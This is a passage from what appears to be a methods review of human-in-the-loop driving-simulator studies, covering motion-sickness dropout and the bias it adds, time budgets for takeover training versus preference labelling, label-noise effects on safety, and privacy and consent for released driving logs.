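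In a simulator, the eyes register movement that the body doesn't feel, and this makes some people ill. Zhuang and colleagues lost 12 of the 32 participants in their EEG study to motion sickness or lack of engagement, even though sessions lasted only about six minutes and people could rest as long as they needed in between. The researchers suggest that foveated rendering might help with the sickness. It draws full detail only where the person is looking, which leaves the computer more capacity to keep the picture smooth.

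Losses like these are common. The meta-analysis *Factors Associated With Virtual Reality Sickness in Head-Mounted Displays* found that an average of 15.6 per cent of participants dropped out because of sickness across 46 experiments with headsets. The average leaves out studies that didn't mention dropouts, so it is too high if most of those studies had none. People also drop out when using screens. In *Confident but incomplete*, 13 of 45 participants stopped because of sickness in a fixed simulator with a wide curved screen.

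Age makes a large difference to how many participants withdraw because of sickness. In *Age Differences in Visual-Auditory Self-Motion Perception during a Simulated Driving Task*, 14 of 32 people aged 65 or over withdrew for this reason, compared with only 3 of 23 people aged 18 to 35. This reduced the share of older people from 58 per cent of those recruited to 47 per cent of those who remained. A study that recruits a wide range of ages can therefore end up with a younger sample than planned.

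Researchers can give the remaining older participants more weight, but this works only if they resemble the ones who left. In general, the error that dropout adds to an average is

$$m_{\text{stayed}}-m_{\text{all}}=q\,(m_{\text{stayed}}-m_{\text{left}})$$

where $q$ is the share of people who left and each $m$ is an average score. Suppose ten people try a jittery learner. Six tolerate it and would rate their stress at 4, while four feel ill and would rate it at 1. The average for all ten is 2.8. If the four leave before filling in the questionnaire, the average is 4.0, and the method that made them ill looks relaxing.

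Dropout can also distort a comparison between groups. *Medical Marijuana Initiation and Simulated Driving Performance Among Mid-to-Late-Life Adults* compared people starting medical marijuana with a control group. Only 12 of 23 people in the marijuana group and 6 of 21 in the control group completed the simulated drives at both time points. Sickness was the main reason the others did not. The difference in sickness rates could have been due to chance (p = 0.07), but comparing only those who finished would still mean comparing groups that had been selected differently.

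For a takeover study, the simplest precaution is to ask participants about sickness and stress after every session, including sessions that end early. Researchers also need to recruit more people than they intend to analyse. To finish with ten participants, they would need to recruit 12 at the meta-analysis's dropout rate, or 16 at Zhuang and colleagues' exclusion rate.

### A time budget

Peng and colleagues report that PVP took about an hour to learn to drive well in MetaDrive with a gamepad. If ten participants each train five methods for an hour, the training alone takes 50 hours. The other figures in this budget are assumptions:

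| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 people, 5 methods, 1 hour each | 50 |
| Practice | 20 minutes per person | 3 |
| Failed runs | 1 session in 10 repeated | 5 |
| Setting up and debriefing | 15 minutes for each of 55 sessions | 14 |
| Total | | 72 |

With one simulator, this takes about two working weeks. The three-hour rest adds little to the total because other participants can use the simulator in the meantime. It is more of a burden on the participants, who can fit only two sessions into an eight-hour day and so have to come in on three days.

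The budget covers one run of each method per person, which is enough to detect only fairly large differences between methods. A second run adds at least 50 hours. Methods that start from recorded driving also take more time. The 30,000 steps that Li and colleagues used to warm up two of their comparison methods take 50 minutes to drive, or more than eight hours for ten people. Shorter sessions save time, and PVP learned its route in *Grand Theft Auto V* in 16 minutes, but researchers can't tell from such a short session whether a method becomes tiring after an hour.

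Zhuang and colleagues' labellers spent ten hours on 2,000 comparisons between clips. Playing every pair once, side by side, would take just over an hour, so most of the time evidently went on replaying clips, deciding and recording the answers. Shorter clips would therefore save little time.

If ten participants each labelled their own set of 2,000 pairs at that speed, they would need 100 hours in total, twice the training time for the five takeover methods. However, researchers can use the same labels to train any number of algorithms, while each takeover method needs new sessions because the corrections depend on what the learner does. At ten hours of sessions per takeover method, the two approaches take the same time for ten methods, and labelling takes less time for more than ten. Labellers can also work in parallel on ordinary computers.

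Fewer labels may be enough. In Gong and colleagues' tests on eight simulated robot tasks with synthetic labels, PRESA earned about the same reward with 500 pairs as with 10,000, but its average cost rose from 0.81 with 10,000 pairs to 1.09 with 500, just over the limit of 1. At 18 seconds each, 500 comparisons would take two and a half hours. PRESA also needs safety labels, which could bring the total to five hours.

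Hurrying the labellers would be a poor way to save time, because labelling mistakes can make the trained agent less safe. In one of the robot tasks, the safety cost rose from 0.09 to 0.92 when the researchers reversed 20 per cent of the safety labels, and to 1.49 when they reversed 30 per cent.

### What to publish and what to keep private

Other researchers can repeat a study only if they know exactly what participants were told. Srewa and colleagues published their instructions, which asked conservative drivers to aim for 10 to 15 mph on ordinary streets and 25 to 35 mph on highways. They also checked the recordings to see whether people complied. Conservative drivers averaged 11.5 mph while moving, on mostly urban routes. In a takeover study, researchers could similarly stage mistakes and check who stepped in, and when.

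A paper should also state how many people started, how many dropped out and why, how much they practised, what they were paid, and who produced each run. Gong and colleagues don't say how many labellers they used, so nobody can estimate what it would cost to repeat their study.

Papers should report the control device used for every method, not just the new one. In Peng and colleagues' tests, HACO completed 36 per cent of test trips after training with a steering wheel, 14 per cent with a keyboard and none with a gamepad, apparently in one run each. Papers should also give the step rate, any measured delay in the controls, and the rule for discarding a failed run. Researchers should set that rule before seeing any results. Otherwise they may blame a bad result on a distracted participant and repeat the run, but keep a good result from someone equally distracted.

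Publishing the full takeover logs would allow others to study when people step in and to build more realistic software experts, but driving records are a kind of personal data. Srewa and colleagues recorded only the simulator's state and the control inputs, with no audio or video of participants, and removed identifying information before releasing the data. Even so, the way a person uses the pedals and wheel may be distinctive enough to link two recordings of the same driver. The recordings of Zhuang and colleagues are more sensitive because they also include brain activity and eye movements.

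Connecting each run to a person also makes participants easier to identify, particularly in small samples. *Confident but incomplete* had a final sample of 29 men and 2 women. If its records were public and listed each driver's sex, anyone who knew a particular woman had taken part could narrow her data down to two records. Researchers can reduce this risk by giving participants random codes and publishing age and sex only for the group as a whole.

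Consent forms should also explain what happens if someone withdraws later. Researchers can delete their own copy of a recording but not copies that others have downloaded, and a policy already trained on the recording would have to be retrained without it. A fair arrangement is to let participants have their data removed up to a set date before the dataset is released.
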